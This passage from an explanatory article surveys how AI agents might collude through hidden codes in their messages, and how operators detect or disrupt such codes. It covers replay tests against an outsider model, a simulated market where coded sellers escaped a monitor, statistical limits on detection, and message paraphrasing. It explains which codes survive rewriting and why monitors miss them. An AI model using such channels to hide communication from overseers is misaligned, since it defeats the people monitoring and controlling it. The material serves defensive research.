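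- Against a second altered sender, which kept the normal statistics of the messages, the same informed monitor scored only 0.540 on sets of 16. That sender still conveyed the bit correctly 97.7% of the time.

A passive monitor can miss a leak because it sees the messages but not the private records behind them. Suppose every message names the correct route and ends in one of two harmless phrases. An honest sender picks the phrase by tossing a coin, while a leaking sender picks it according to a private bit that is 0 in half of all records. Each phrase then appears in half of the messages from either sender. The monitor could not tell the two senders apart however many messages it read, because they differ only in whether the phrase depends on the record.

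An auditor with the records could quickly tell an honest sender from one that signals a private bit through its choice of phrase. An honest sender's phrasing would match the bit ten times in a row with a probability of one in 1,024. The auditor would have to know which private fact to check, and the records wouldn't help if the two agents shared a fresh secret key for each message. Still, operators who run their own agents usually have the records and can keep them alongside the original messages.

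Pandey and colleagues also found that a leak can be harder to detect when the honest model reveals less private information. Their informed monitor succeeded against the first altered sender partly because the honest model, despite its instructions, stated at least one private field in 18.8% of its messages. In the balanced case they analyze, the change a monitor can detect is proportional to how much honest messages already reveal.

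### Replaying a message to an outsider

The originals are most useful for testing how the receiver reacts to them. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) proposes a test that needs only logged prompts and a paraphraser:

1. Take a prompt that the receiver got during a real run and replay it several times with the original message.
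2. Replay it with a paraphrase of the message, and measure how much the receiver's actions change.
3. Repeat both steps with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that has the public history but not the receiver's private instructions or notes.
4. Subtract the outsider's change from the receiver's.

The change is the total variation distance between the two distributions of actions, ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|, where *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*) are the shares of replies that choose action *a* after the original and after the paraphrase. Suppose a seller can either lower its price or hold it. If it lowers the price in 90% of replays with the original message and 30% with the paraphrase, the distance is 0.6. If the outsider acts the same way in both cases, its distance is 0 and the gap is 0.6.

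Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running DeepSeek v4-flash. In some markets, two of the sellers had private instructions to use a simple code in the wording of their messages. Claude Haiku 5.5 served as an ordinary monitor and read all the sellers' messages. Each condition had ten markets.

| Condition | Gap between partner and outsider | Markets flagged by the monitor |
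|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intentions | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and a code | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| A code and openly stated intentions | 0.48 to 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

The monitor flagged honest markets more often than markets with only a code, because the other sellers openly discussed minimum prices. When it read only the messages of the seller sending the code, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

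The replay test separated the markets with a code from the rest, but under easy conditions. A script wrote the coded messages, paraphrasing reliably destroyed the code, and the agents didn't know about the test. A code carried by the meaning of a message would survive paraphrasing and produce no gap. If the code came from habits in the model's weights, the outsider would share it and the gap would shrink. Denamganaï suggests checking for this by adding an outsider from another developer. The test also misses agents that collude through a shared reward without exchanging hidden messages.

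An operator who delivers only rewritten messages could run the same comparison in reverse by replaying the stored original to a copy of the receiver. If the copy acts differently from the real receiver, but an outsider acts the same on both versions, the original may have contained a code. The difference may also arise because the rewriter changed the meaning, so someone has to compare the two texts before accusing the agents. No one appears to have tried this.

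### Agents that belong to different operators

No single operator can replay everyone's agents on shared marketplaces and review platforms. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a detector for this situation that uses only what an outsider can observe, namely messages, tool calls and their timing.

The detector combines several statistics. One estimates how much an agent's output reveals about later outcomes, such as who wins an auction, across many runs. Another tests whether the real pairing of agents with outcomes stands out from pairings made by shuffling the agents' identities. Others flag unusual wording, timing or tool use. The detector sets its alarm threshold using episodes known to be innocent, with a target false alarm rate of 1% or 0.1%.

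Ghanem has not yet measured how well this works, and labels every result in the paper's tables a placeholder. The theoretical limit is more solid. If α is the false alarm rate and ε is the divergence between normal and covert behavior (a measure of how different their statistics are), then

detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2).

With a 1% false alarm rate and an ε of 0.005, no detector can catch more than 6% of cases. If the evidence from independent messages adds up, a hundred times as many messages raise ε to 0.5 and the limit to 51%. A monitor that sees only a quarter of those messages can catch at most 26%. A real detector may do much worse than these limits.

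Even a low false alarm rate can overwhelm the people who check the alarms. Suppose one message in 10,000 is covert, and a detector catches half of them with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 50 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about one alarm in 21 would be real. Such a detector is better for deciding which agents to investigate than for proving collusion.

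Rewriting can make this kind of detection easier. A sender needs more redundancy to get a payload past a rewriter, and that usually leaves a larger trace in the original messages. Ghanem's limits assume a passive monitor, and Ghanem suggests that a monitor that interferes with the traffic could do better. The monitor also needs to combine statistics from different sessions, because a detector that restarts with each session can miss a faint signal spread across many of them.

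### Cheap insurance or false confidence

The case for routine rewriting is that it removes crude channels without anyone having to find them first. Roger and Greenblatt's benchmark suggests that rewriting can have little downside, at least for mathematical explanations. A code that agents have picked up by accident may be fragile, and rewriting might break it before it becomes useful to them. In games run by Dineen and colleagues, even pairs that adapted to the rewriter communicated less accurately than pairs without one.

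The argument against rewriting messages is that it makes agents fail at some of their work and that operators then trust it too much. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, call paraphrasing insufficient because it doesn't remove information carried by a message's meaning and often lowers performance. After the ChatDev experiment, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues concluded that simple paraphrasing doesn't offer an acceptable trade-off in realistic settings. Rewriting also doesn't block channels outside the message text.

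Rewriting can give operators false confidence. In the three games with rewriting from the start, most of the secret findings still got through despite a confidentiality instruction and a working paraphraser. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn against relying only on detection, and the same caution applies to rewriting. They recommend limits on permissions, resources and shared state that contain the harm even if no one notices the collusion.

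The two sides disagree less about exact methods that take little compute than about paraphrasing. Character normalization and re-encoding are worth using on almost any channel, except on text they would damage. Replacing messages with fixed values is even better when the receiver needs nothing more. Paraphrasing makes most sense for prose that crosses a confidentiality boundary, such as a summary sent from an agent with access to medical records to one without. It makes less sense inside a software team whose members are all allowed to see the same files, because there is little to keep confidential and paraphrasing could damage many of the messages.

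Operators can measure how much the rewriter lowers their own team's success rate by running the same tasks with and without it. Fifty attempts per condition, as in the ChatDev experiment, are enough to detect only large drops. Reliably detecting a drop from 90% to 85% would take about 680 attempts per condition.
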